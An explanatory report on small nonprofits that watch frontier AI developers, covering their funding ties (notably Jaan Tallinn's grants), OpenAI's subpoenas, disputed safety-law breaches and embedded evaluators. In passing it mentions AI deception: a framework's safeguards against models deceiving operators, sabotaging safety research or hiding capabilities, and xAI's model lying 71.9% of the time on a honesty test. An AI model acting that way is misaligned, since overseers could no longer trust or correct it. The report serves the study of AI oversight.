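# Funding dependence and legal pressure on AI watchdog nonprofits

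## The organizations that watch AI developers

An AI watchdog is an outside organization that tracks what AI developers do and publishes where they depart from their promises or from good practice. Watchdogs mainly track frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Few groups do this work, and all are much smaller than the companies. The best known are the Midas Project, AI Lab Watch, SaferAI and Encode. Most depend on philanthropic grants, and some of that money comes from people who own shares in the companies the groups watch. In 2025, OpenAI served subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) on at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. Encode and the Midas Project both received subpoenas, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

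### What developers promise

A frontier developer makes its main safety promises in a document it writes itself, called a safety framework. The details vary, but the company names an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, and sets a threshold for it. It then tests its models and commits to particular safeguards for any that cross the threshold. OpenAI's version is the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such a policy. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the major US developers promised world leaders that they would follow theirs.

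AI companies have mostly been left to hold themselves to their safety commitments. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a 2026 article for the Midas Project, Gallagher blames the arrangement rather than the people, because a company writes the rules and then judges its own performance against them while its competitors keep building. Her clearest example is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In August 2025, xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on that test. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model for writing code.

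There is testimony from inside the companies as well. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because an honest finding that a model had crossed a threshold could force a ruinous slowdown. (He added that he did not think Anthropic had in fact made unreasonable calls under that pressure.)

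Some of these promises now have legal force. SB 53, a California law in effect since January 2026, requires major AI developers to publish and follow a framework for preventing catastrophic risks, and prohibits misleading statements about whether they follow it. The state's attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The company still chooses what to promise, however. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, described the law's demand as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Gallagher doubts that a $1 million fine deters a company valued at $730 billion, and she points out that no one independently checks whether a developer has followed its framework. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that a law that leaves the content open may be better, because the technology changes too fast for lawmakers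 to write good standards into law. Gallagher agrees that legislators should stay out of the technical details, but she doesn't want companies to decide them either, and she proposes independent standard-setters like those in financial accounting. Illinois has gone further than California with SB 315, which requires third-party audits. An audit against a weak standard does little, though, and a company that has promised very little will pass.

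### How a watchdog finds a breach

Most of the watchdogs' work is reading. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the company's first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires models with that rating to have special safeguards against misalignment, which here means deceiving operators, sabotaging safety research or hiding capabilities. The Midas Project compared the framework with the safety report released alongside the model and found an acknowledgment on page 29 that the measures in place might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It then publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53.

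OpenAI denied violating the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant the safeguards only for models that combine high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy but conceded that it had no definitive test for it and relied on proxies. The Midas Project replied that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, read the documents and wrote that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

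So the allegation remained unproven, but part of the watchdog's case does not depend on who is right about the law. OpenAI itself said the wording was unclear, and it clarified the wording in the report released with the model, though it could have done so earlier. Few people would have known there was anything to dispute if an outsider had not read both documents.

Watchdogs sometimes have to ask developers whether they followed their own safety commitments. Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, it released a new version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about risk evaluations, a spokesperson said that the mode ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations covered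 it. When asked again, Google said it had also run additional evaluations. A week after the Deep Think release, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher infers from this that users had been using an unannounced model for seven days. Anyone can check the dates and scores, but Google's statements are also compatible with a more ordinary explanation.

Comparing versions of a policy also reveals weakened promises that someone reading only the current version would miss. Anthropic's policy once committed the company to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that commitment. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic had also published a separate, less detailed document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law, so the more detailed promises stayed voluntary. Neither step was a breach, since a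 company may rewrite its own policy.

The accounts of Google, xAI and Anthropic come from the Midas Project, which has an obvious interest in finding fault. They are consistent with a separate review, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose outside reviewers concluded that even the leaders in safety practice were retreating from earlier commitments. Anthropic got the best grade, a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The Future of Life Institute is hardly neutral, since it campaigns on AI risk and gives money to Encode, but it uses its own panel and grading.

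### Legal forms and public filings

The main types of American nonprofit are named after sections of the tax code. A 501(c)(3) is a charity whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, and in exchange it may do only a limited amount of lobbying. A 501(c)(4) is a social welfare organization, which may lobby for its cause without limit, but its donors get no deduction. The first form suits a group that reads policies and publishes findings, while a group that exists to pass bills has good reason to choose the second.

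Both kinds file Form 990 with the tax authority every year. The public copy shows revenue, spending and senior staff pay, but not the names of donors to these groups. Smaller organizations disclose less. According to the notes on the *Peoples Justice Project* entry in ProPublica's database of nonprofit filings, a group with under $200,000 in revenue and under $500,000 in assets files a shorter form, and one with under $50,000 in revenue need only send an electronic postcard confirming that it still exists. The smallest watchdogs, where a single grant can decide whether anyone draws a salary, therefore disclose the least. Outsiders who want to know who funds them depend on what the group or its funders choose to announce.

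A general-support grant goes to an organization to spend as it sees fit, while a project grant pays for one agreed piece of work. General support lets a watchdog choose its own targets. It also tends to cover salaries and rent, which makes it hard to replace.

### The four groups

The groups differ too much to treat as one type. For example, AI Lab Watch had no funder at launch, and Encode lobbies more than it monitors.

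| | Midas Project | AI Lab Watch | SaferAI | Encode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder, year | Tyler Johnston, 2024 | Zach Stein-Perlman, 2024 | Siméon Campos, 2023 | Sneha Revanur, 2020 |
| Legal form | 501(c)(3) | None at launch | Nonprofit in Paris | 501(c)(4) |
| Staff | One full-time in mid-2025 | One person | At least six, many of the team junior | Ten on its website in 2026 |
| Budget | Under $25,000 spent by late 2024; about $50,000 then in cash and pending grants | Unfunded at launch | No total announced; leaders saw room for €2 million or more in new funding | No total on its website |
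| Main products | Watchtower, Seoul Commitment Tracker, *The OpenAI Files* | Scorecard, newsletter | Ratings of safety frameworks, work on standards | State and federal bills, coalitions |
| Output in 2026 | Two allegations under SB 53, investigations of industry lobbying | None | Joint paper on risk management | Campaigns for state AI laws, comment on OpenAI's compliance |
| Late 2026 | Active | No upkeep since September 2025 | Active in 2026 | Active |

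Johnston started the Midas Project in the summer of 2024. He had worked at the Humane League and the Good Food Institute, and on a Future of Life Institute podcast he discussed applying the animal-rights movement's watchdog tactics to AI companies. According to a funding appeal late that year, Johnston was the Midas Project's only full-time employee, and it had spent less than $25,000. He estimated that it had enough money for about a year. It had roughly $50,000 in the bank and in pending grants, which comes to a little over $4,000 a month for all its expenses.

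The fundraising appeal is unusually frank. Johnston wrote that the group had no strong record of changing what companies do. Its first campaign asked an AI coding startup to test its models for dangerous capabilities and obtained an acceptable use policy instead. He also passed on feedback that some institutional funders found the group hard to support because adversarial work carries reputational and legal risk. He wrote this before OpenAI sent any of its subpoenas. The Midas Project refuses direct contributions from the companies it monitors and from their leaders.

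Its early products were trackers. The Seoul Commitment Tracker, from February 2025, graded developers on whether they had kept the promises they made at the summit. Most of the findings were negative, though Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* also relayed credit to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for addressing serious risks such as biological weapons and deceptive models. Watchtower, a public dashboard, logs changes to safety policies and apparent violations of them.

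The group became much better known through *The OpenAI Files* (2025), a report it published on June 18 with the Tech Oversight Project, a nonprofit that campaigns on large technology companies. The two groups collected evidence on OpenAI's planned restructuring, Altman's integrity, transparency and safety, and conflicts of interest on the board. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, putting a for-profit company under a nonprofit foundation. It had once capped its investors' profits at 100 times their stake, so that the proceeds of an AI able to do all human labor would go to humanity, and the report documented the plan to remove such limits. According to the press release, Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the report draws on over 200 sources, with testimony from dozens of former employees.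 Some of them described restrictive nondisclosure agreements and threats to equity they had already earned. The two groups compiled the report to support a position, and they wanted OpenAI to keep the profit caps. The report is useful to others mainly because it gathers the sources in one place.

In 2026 the Midas Project continued to review AI companies' policies and began tracking the industry's political spending. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, covered the group's September allegation that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including ones on loss of control over a model. Johnston (2026), in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, described suspicious similarities in posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. The newsletter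 Obsolete credits Johnston with discovering that Build American AI, the sister nonprofit of the industry super PAC Leading the Future, had made payments to a contractor. In June the Midas Project and the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported that Leading the Future had funded fake accounts that pushed calls for violence. The Midas Project's old partner, the Tech Oversight Project, covered that story in *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*.

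AI Lab Watch was a website that Zach Stein-Perlman launched in the spring of 2024. He described it as unincorporated, unfunded and "just me". He listed actions that developers should take to make their models safer, searched the public record for evidence of each, and scored the companies. He also wrote short, blunt posts on particular promises. In one 2024 post he argued that AI companies were not really using external evaluators, and in another he called Google DeepMind's new framework weak and unambitious.

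Stein-Perlman rebuilt the scorecard from scratch in May 2025. It gave seven developers a percentage in each of several categories, such as preparing to prevent catastrophic misuse or to protect a model's code from the most capable spies, and readers could click on any cell to see the basis for the score. In one row, five of the seven companies scored zero and the best got 5%. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman (2025) admitted that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why the site then had so many numbers, he answered that they carried real information and that he knew of no better substitute. Another reader asked what a score of 37% was supposed to mean.

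He had also acknowledged at the launch that, although he shared the impression that Google had better security than OpenAI or Anthropic, he could not find objective criteria based on public information that would capture it. An outsider's scores depend on what companies disclose as well as what they do. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, and the last of the newsletter's 20 issues dates from the same month, according to Reletter's *AI Lab Watch* listing.

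Stein-Perlman had thought from the start that a scorecard meant for public attention would need a credible organization and recognized experts who scored by a set process. SaferAI, which Siméon Campos founded in 2023, is closer to that description. It works on AI risk management from Paris. A grant record on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects in public, describes many of the team as junior, including Campos, and says the more experienced members come mostly from neighboring fields, such as aviation standards and risk management outside AI. According to the same record, Campos draws no salary from SaferAI and lives on other grants. SaferAI says there that it has several institutional and private funders from the wider AI safety field but cannot publish a detailed list. Besides the ratings, its staff have contributed to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and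 to standards work in the United States and at the OECD.

SaferAI's researchers base their rating criteria for AI companies on the risk management principles of other high-risk industries. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) applied 65 of these criteria to the frameworks of twelve companies. The criteria cover four areas: whether the company identifies its risks, how it analyzes and evaluates them, how it treats them, and who inside the company is responsible. The criteria are weighted, so some gaps lower a rating more than others. This method is more systematic than Stein-Perlman's but narrower, because it grades what a company has committed to on paper. A developer could earn a good rating and then ignore its framework, and detecting that would take something like Watchtower. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a longer study, lists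 three SaferAI staff members among its 29 authors.

Encode is the oldest of the four and the least like a watchdog. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, at 15, as a network of student volunteers. In a May 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, she said volunteer energy had been hard to turn into results, so Encode moved to building coalitions of people who already had a stake in AI policy, among them conservative family groups, actors, and mothers who had lost children. Congress.wiki lists it as a 501(c)(4) that has hired an outside lobbying firm. In 2026 Encode listed ten people on its website, including two co-executive directors and two lawyers, and said it takes no money from corporations, foreign governments or executives at top AI companies.

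Encode works mainly on legislation. A California State Assembly analysis lists it, under its earlier name Encode Justice, as one of three sponsors of SB 53, and the group also counts New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois audit law as successes. Revanur values SB 53 because a large state now has officials whose job is to deal with AI companies, and who could act quickly if the federal government does not. She does not claim that the law changed much directly, since many developers were already publishing safety plans.

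Encode still does some monitoring of AI developers, usually OpenAI. Calvin's public analysis of the GPT-5.3-Codex documents is one example. Earlier, Encode had filed a court brief opposing OpenAI's restructuring and helped lead Not For Private Gain, a campaign to keep OpenAI's nonprofit in control. After Encode filed the brief, a sheriff's deputy came to Calvin's home during dinner with a subpoena from OpenAI.

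## What it means for a watchdog to be independent

A watchdog is independent if it would investigate and publish the same things even if its funders' and targets' interests were different. One way to test this is to imagine those interests reversed. Suppose a watchdog depends on grants from someone who owns shares in Anthropic, and it publishes a report on a promise that OpenAI broke. Now suppose the funder owns shares in OpenAI instead, while the evidence, the staff and the grant stay the same. The watchdog is independent, at least on this subject, if it would still publish the report just as soon and with the same criticism, rather than softening it or working on something else that month.

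This exercise has to hold the grant fixed, because a funder with other interests might never have supported the group at all. How funders choose groups is a separate problem. They can pick groups that already share their views and then never interfere with their work. Each group would pass the test, but the field as a whole could still examine some companies much more closely than others.

A watchdog can lose independence to the companies it monitors as well as to its funders. If it drops a subject because a company might sue or stop answering its questions, it has lost some independence even if its funders never interfere.

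### Neutrality, accuracy and appearance

An independent watchdog can take sides. The Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project wanted OpenAI to keep its profit caps when they compiled *The OpenAI Files*, and they were independent if they would have wanted this regardless of who funded them. A watchdog that avoids taking positions because its main donor dislikes controversy is neutral but not independent.

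Independence also does not guarantee that a watchdog is right. Stein-Perlman had no funder to please when he launched AI Lab Watch, but he could not find public evidence of the better security he believed Google had. A dependent watchdog, meanwhile, can show bias without publishing anything false. For example, it might publish ten accurate reports on one company and none on its rival.

The appearance of independence is hard to separate from independence itself, and some people think they are the same thing. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticizes the nonprofits that test AI models and argues that nobody can measure independence in absolute terms. For him, it depends on whether a reasonable outsider would see the evaluator as free from undue influence. He points out that METR applies a similar test to itself, asking whether a reasonable person outside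 METR would trust an assessment materially less after reading the full details of its staff's conflicts of interest.

How a donation looks to outsiders is a good test of whether to disclose it, but a poor definition of independence. Under that definition, a watchdog could lose its independence because a newspaper ran a misleading story about its donors, and regain it by keeping their names secret. Appearances still matter a great deal. The Midas Project, for example, can't fine anyone, so its allegations have an effect only if reporters and officials believe them.

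### Conflicts of interest

Nobody can run the reversal test directly, since the world with the interests reversed doesn't exist, so people deciding how far to trust a watchdog look at its circumstances instead. The standard way of doing this comes from medicine. In 2009, in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, an Institute of Medicine committee defined a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's judgment about a primary one. The welfare of patients is an example of a primary interest, while secondary interests include money, career advancement and favors to friends.

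On this definition, a conflict of interest is a risk to judgment, not proof of bias. A watchdog whose funder owns shares in a developer has a conflict even if the money has never changed what it published. The committee noted that professionals often mistake the mention of a conflict for an accusation, take offense, and reply that they would never let money sway them.

A better reply is to ask critics to judge the work and ignore the funding. The committee rejected this argument for medicine, because most patients cannot assess a doctor's decision and those who can may do so only after the damage is done. The reply is stronger coming from a watchdog, because readers can check its published reports. Anyone could open OpenAI's safety report at page 29, for example, and see whether the Midas Project had described it fairly. But readers cannot check the reports a watchdog decided not to write.

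The committee also warned against a separate category of "perceived" conflicts. Such a category invites charges based on whatever looks suspicious to uninformed people. It also implies that a conflict isn't real until someone has given in to it, although giving in is a different and worse offense.

The committee judged the severity of a conflict of interest by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. Influence is more likely when the sum is large relative to the institution's budget, when the relationship is long and close, and when the recipient has a lot of discretion. Watchdogs have a lot of discretion, since choosing what to investigate is most of their job. The harm is greater when many people rely on the judgment and nobody independent reviews it. Small sums can also be a risk, because the research the committee reviewed suggests that even minor gifts can influence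 people without their noticing.

### Dependence on a funder

A conflict of interest puts pressure on a watchdog only if the watchdog needs something from the funder. The usual account of that need is resource dependence theory, which Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik set out in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). They argue that whoever controls what an organization needs can influence what it does. The strength of that influence depends on how important the resource is, how much control the other party has over who gets it, and whether the organization could get it elsewhere. An internet connection, for example, is important despite its low cost, because a watchdog could not work for a day without one. But it is also easy to replace, so the provider has no influence over what the group publishes.

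Two hypothetical watchdogs each have a budget of $500,000 a year and $250,000 in the bank. Watchdog A gets 70% of its income from one foundation and the rest from small donations. Watchdog B has ten funders that each provide 10% of its income. Both have a runway of six months, meaning their cash would cover six months of spending if all income stopped. Each then loses its largest funder and keeps spending at the same rate.

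| | Watchdog A | Watchdog B |
|---|---|---|
| Income lost | $350,000 | $50,000 |
| Income left | $150,000 | $450,000 |
| Monthly shortfall | about $29,200 | about $4,200 |
| Time until the cash runs out | under 9 months | 5 years |

If B loses a funder, it can take its time finding a replacement or leave a post vacant. If A loses the foundation's support, it has less than nine months to find seven new funders of the size B relies on, or it will have to dismiss most of its staff. A's director knows this when she decides whether to publish something the foundation won't like, so she can feel pressure even if the foundation makes no threat and wants nothing from her.

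B's position, though, depends on its ten funders deciding separately. If five of them follow the same adviser, or made their money in the same company, B could lose $250,000 at once, and its cash would then last a year. A's position may be better than it looks if the foundation has already paid for three years of general support, because it can't take the money back over one report and has less influence over A until renewal comes near. The share of income from the largest funder is still the most useful single figure to ask for, but it needs these corrections.

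### Evidence from pollution audits and drug trials

Many groups that depend on a funder say the funding makes no difference, and in most fields there is no way to check. An exception is an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories that could pollute heavily had to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. On paper, the regulator could revoke a dishonest auditor's certificate, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row.

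*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment run with the regulator on 473 factories. The researchers put about half of the factories, chosen at random, under new rules for two years. They randomly assigned each of these factories an auditor and paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Factories under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 on average. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers'.

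Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The misreporting was clearest for particulate matter, the soot and dust in smoke. Auditors reported 93% of factories as within the limit, but the engineers' measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. Auditors also reported 73% of factories as just under the limit, where the readings would attract little notice, compared with 19% in the engineers' data.

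The new rules made a false pass 80% less likely. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported higher pollution when the factory wasn't paying them. The factories then cut their emissions, and the dirtiest ones cut the most.

Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the source of the money. The repeat visits and the higher fee may account for much of it. Under the old rules, the typical fee didn't cover the cost of sampling, which suggests that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

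The evidence from medicine is broader but less clear-cut. In the Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) examined whether drug and device studies have different outcomes when the manufacturer pays for them. For this version of the review, they searched databases up to 2015 for papers that quantitatively compared industry-sponsored studies with others. The review covers 75 papers, according to Global Family Doctor's *Industry sponsorship influences research outcomes*.

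Manufacturers' studies had more favorable conclusions and results on how well the product worked. Standard checks for bias in a study's methods did not explain the difference. In six of the papers, Lundh and colleagues could also compare each study's conclusions with its own results. The two agreed 0.83 times as often in industry-sponsored studies as in the others (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98). However, sponsors were not assigned at random. Companies may fund products that already look promising, which could explain some of the gap.

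In both fields the payer had a direct stake in the result, because the factory wanted to pass and the manufacturer wanted to sell its product. A foundation that pays a watchdog to examine OpenAI usually gains nothing if OpenAI comes out well, and a funder who is worried about AI might prefer that it come out badly. So neither the size nor the direction of the bias in those fields can be assumed to apply to philanthropic grants, and the 80% drop in false passes in Gujarat doesn't predict what would happen if a watchdog changed funders.

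Watchdogs, like auditors, have an incentive to win repeat business. An auditor in Gujarat gained from a reputation for leniency because other factories would hire it. Watchdogs need their funding renewed, and funders talk to one another. Before any subpoena arrived, Johnston had heard that some institutions found adversarial work hard to support. The Gujarat study also found that one firm behaved differently under two sets of rules, which is a reason not to rely much on anyone's assurances about their character. A watchdog's readers can learn from the drug studies that sound methods don't rule out bias, which may enter through the choice of question or the wording of the conclusion.

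Gujarat's remedy for pollution auditors would be harder to copy for AI watchdogs. A central fund could pay the watchdogs and assign each one a company at random. But pollution auditors take standard measurements on a fixed schedule, while a good watchdog notices things nobody told it to look for. Assigning the targets would remove much of the funders' influence, but also much of what makes the work valuable.

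### Hard cases

If a junior engineer at Anthropic gives $200 to a watchdog, this is a funder tie because the engineer probably owns shares in the company. The tie is indirect, since neither the company nor its executives gave the money. The gift would be 0.04% of either invented watchdog's budget, and nobody would change a report to keep it.

Small gifts can add up to a large share of a watchdog's income. Few groups disclose as much about their funding as Transluce, a nonprofit lab that evaluates AI models. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, the lab received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. It took nothing from the companies themselves. The donors may well decide separately, but a bad year for Anthropic could stop many of the gifts together. Transluce counts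 only people who worked for a developer when they gave, so the figures would omit someone who had left the month before with a large holding of shares.

Independence is harder to judge when a funder owns shares in a rival of the company being criticized, because the funder may benefit from harsh criticism. For example, a report that damages OpenAI may help Anthropic's shareholders. This conflict of interest is not a reason to dismiss the report, which can still be entirely true. Readers can judge the watchdog's independence by how it treats Anthropic, since criticism of that company could hurt the funder.

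Existing rules for AI evaluators only partly address control by a developer's competitors. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations, has a standard called AEF-1 that bars a developer from controlling the evaluator that examines it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, notes that the standard requires an evaluator to disclose a competitor's stake but doesn't expressly bar a competitor's control. His example is Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and OpenAI named it as an assessor in November 2026. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart specialists already limit competitors' influence on treatment guidelines by letting a panelist with ties to the maker of a competing drug join the discussion but not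 vote on the affected recommendations.

No funder can influence a watchdog that nobody pays, as AI Lab Watch was at launch. But money is only one of the secondary interests on the Institute of Medicine's list. An unpaid critic may hope for a job at one of the companies, or have friends there. The critic also works in their own time, and can run out of it. The Gujarat auditors whose fees didn't cover the sampling show that a checker without enough money may skip part of the checking.

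Evaluators who work inside the companies are the hardest to classify as independent or not. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access much like an employee's. Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold its equity or depend on it financially or operationally. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with similar demands. They want developers not to own or govern an evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on its findings.

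METR appears to meet the conditions about money. It took no payment from Anthropic for assessing how fast the company's AI research was speeding up, though it used free computing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But METR could not do the evaluation without access, which only Anthropic could provide. In resource dependence terms, that is a worse position than Watchdog A's. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also denies that METR is meaningfully independent, citing its staff's social ties to people at AI companies, and argues that under the rules for accountants METR would probably have to recuse itself.

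The company can also limit what an evaluator publishes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied the METR team's equipment and workspace and could require some redactions. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic also refused to give a UK parliamentary committee the full version of METR's report. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, wrote back on December 4 to ask for a confidential copy (*METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, 2026).

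However, METR did publish a conclusion that Anthropic had reason to dislike. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material. The unwelcome finding is some evidence of independence, but it doesn't show what METR would have written if it hadn't needed another invitation.

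OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Sam Altman had promised evaluators employee-level access, but many safety researchers told NPR that the program fell far short (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

The evaluators have been open about their terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and may ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce takes no payment and keeps editorial control, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*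 (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits on its work essential. According to Apollo's own summary, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable.

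These terms protect a finished report but do less about the incentive to win repeat business. Transluce's pilot was due to start in early December and last six weeks, and Transluce plans to follow up in early 2027 with broader access, the details of which are not yet settled. Its staff will therefore be writing up their findings about when OpenAI decides how much access to give them next. Job prospects create a similar incentive. Bak-Coleman found that one person on METR's Anthropic assessment had been in talks with Anthropic about a job, which the AEF-1 checklist doesn't cover.

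An outside watchdog such as The Midas Project needs no one's permission to compare a framework with a safety report, and OpenAI cannot take the documents back once they are public. But the watchdog sees only what companies publish, and a developer can give it less to work with by writing a shorter report.

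## How watchdogs' funders are tied to AI developers

A watchdog has a direct funder tie to an AI developer if the company or one of its executives gives it money. The tie is indirect if the money comes from the company's other employees, who may donate part of what they earn, often in shares. It is also indirect if the money comes from an outside investor who holds the company's shares, or from a foundation whose leaders have relatives or former colleagues at the company.

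That order runs roughly from the strongest tie to the weakest, based on how much control the developer has over the gift. A company can end its own donations the day a critical report appears, but it can't stop an outside shareholder from giving. The order doesn't account for the size of the gift, though, and $500,000 from a shareholder can matter more than $100 from a chief executive.

Anthropic donated $20 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI safeguards. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* reports that the company barred the group from using the money to influence federal elections. The donation is a clear direct tie, but Public First Action is a political group rather than a watchdog. The Midas Project and Encode both refuse money from developers and their executives. Their documented ties to developers are indirect,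 and the largest lead to one man.

### Jaan Tallinn's shares and grants

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, is the main source of money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant program that has supported all four groups. In early 2021, Dario Amodei approached Tallinn and others about investing in his new company, Anthropic, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). That May, Tallinn led the company's first large funding round, which raised $124 million.

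Tallinn put more than $100 million into over 100 startups, including Anthropic and DeepMind. He thought AI was dangerous and invested to "displace money that doesn't care", as he put it in Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. By 2023 he thought the plan had failed, and he complained that people who were concerned in private were reluctant to act in public.

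The plan did make Tallinn very rich. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall* (Faisal, 2026). A Forbes.kz article published the same month has a title that translates as "How Anthropic made one of its first investors a billionaire". It is harder to establish how many shares Tallinn still holds. US securities rules generally require public reports from a listed company's directors, officers and anyone with more than 5% of a class of its shares. At that valuation, 5% of Anthropic would be worth about $75 billion, so an outside investor could own many billions of dollars' worth without reporting it.

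Tallinn publicly argues for measures that would probably make those shares less valuable. In December 2026 he told the BBC that using AI to build more AI "needs to stop", and he warned of human extinction within a few years. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*, reports that he also praised the Trump administration for stopping the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models.

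This is good evidence about Tallinn's motives, but he still has a conflict of interest. He can sincerely want a halt and still gain if Anthropic does better than OpenAI in the meantime. The moratorium he described would let companies keep selling their current models, which could suit a company already ahead. The BBC noted that some dismiss the industry's calls for rules as a way for the biggest developers to protect their lead.

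### How the fund chooses

Tallinn relies on evaluators, called recommenders, to help choose which groups he funds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recruits them for each round to read the applications. Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant that shows how much good another dollar would do after the group has received a given amount. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders to show how far he wants to defer to each. Software then combines the curves into a set of grants. In effect, it gives each successive dollar to the recommender Tallinn values most at that point, who spends it on the applicant they value most.

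The Survival and Flourishing Fund designed its S-Process to favor groups that at least one recommender is excited about over groups that everyone finds acceptable. That should help a watchdog, since adversarial work tends to put off a committee that needs consensus. According to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, twelve recommenders worked across a main track, a fairness track and a freedom track.

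| 2025 round | Total recommended | Awarded before the round ended | Conditional on matching gifts | Largest source of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encode | $516,000 | $234,000 | None | Freedom track, $504,000 |
| AI Lab Watch | $371,000 | $170,000 | None | Main track, $276,000 |
| SaferAI | $311,000 | $90,000 | $111,000 | Freedom track, $307,000 |

The three recommenders on the freedom track accounted for nearly all of Encode's and SaferAI's money. They were Nell Watson, someone who chose to stay anonymous, and Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who often criticizes OpenAI. All three grants were for general support.

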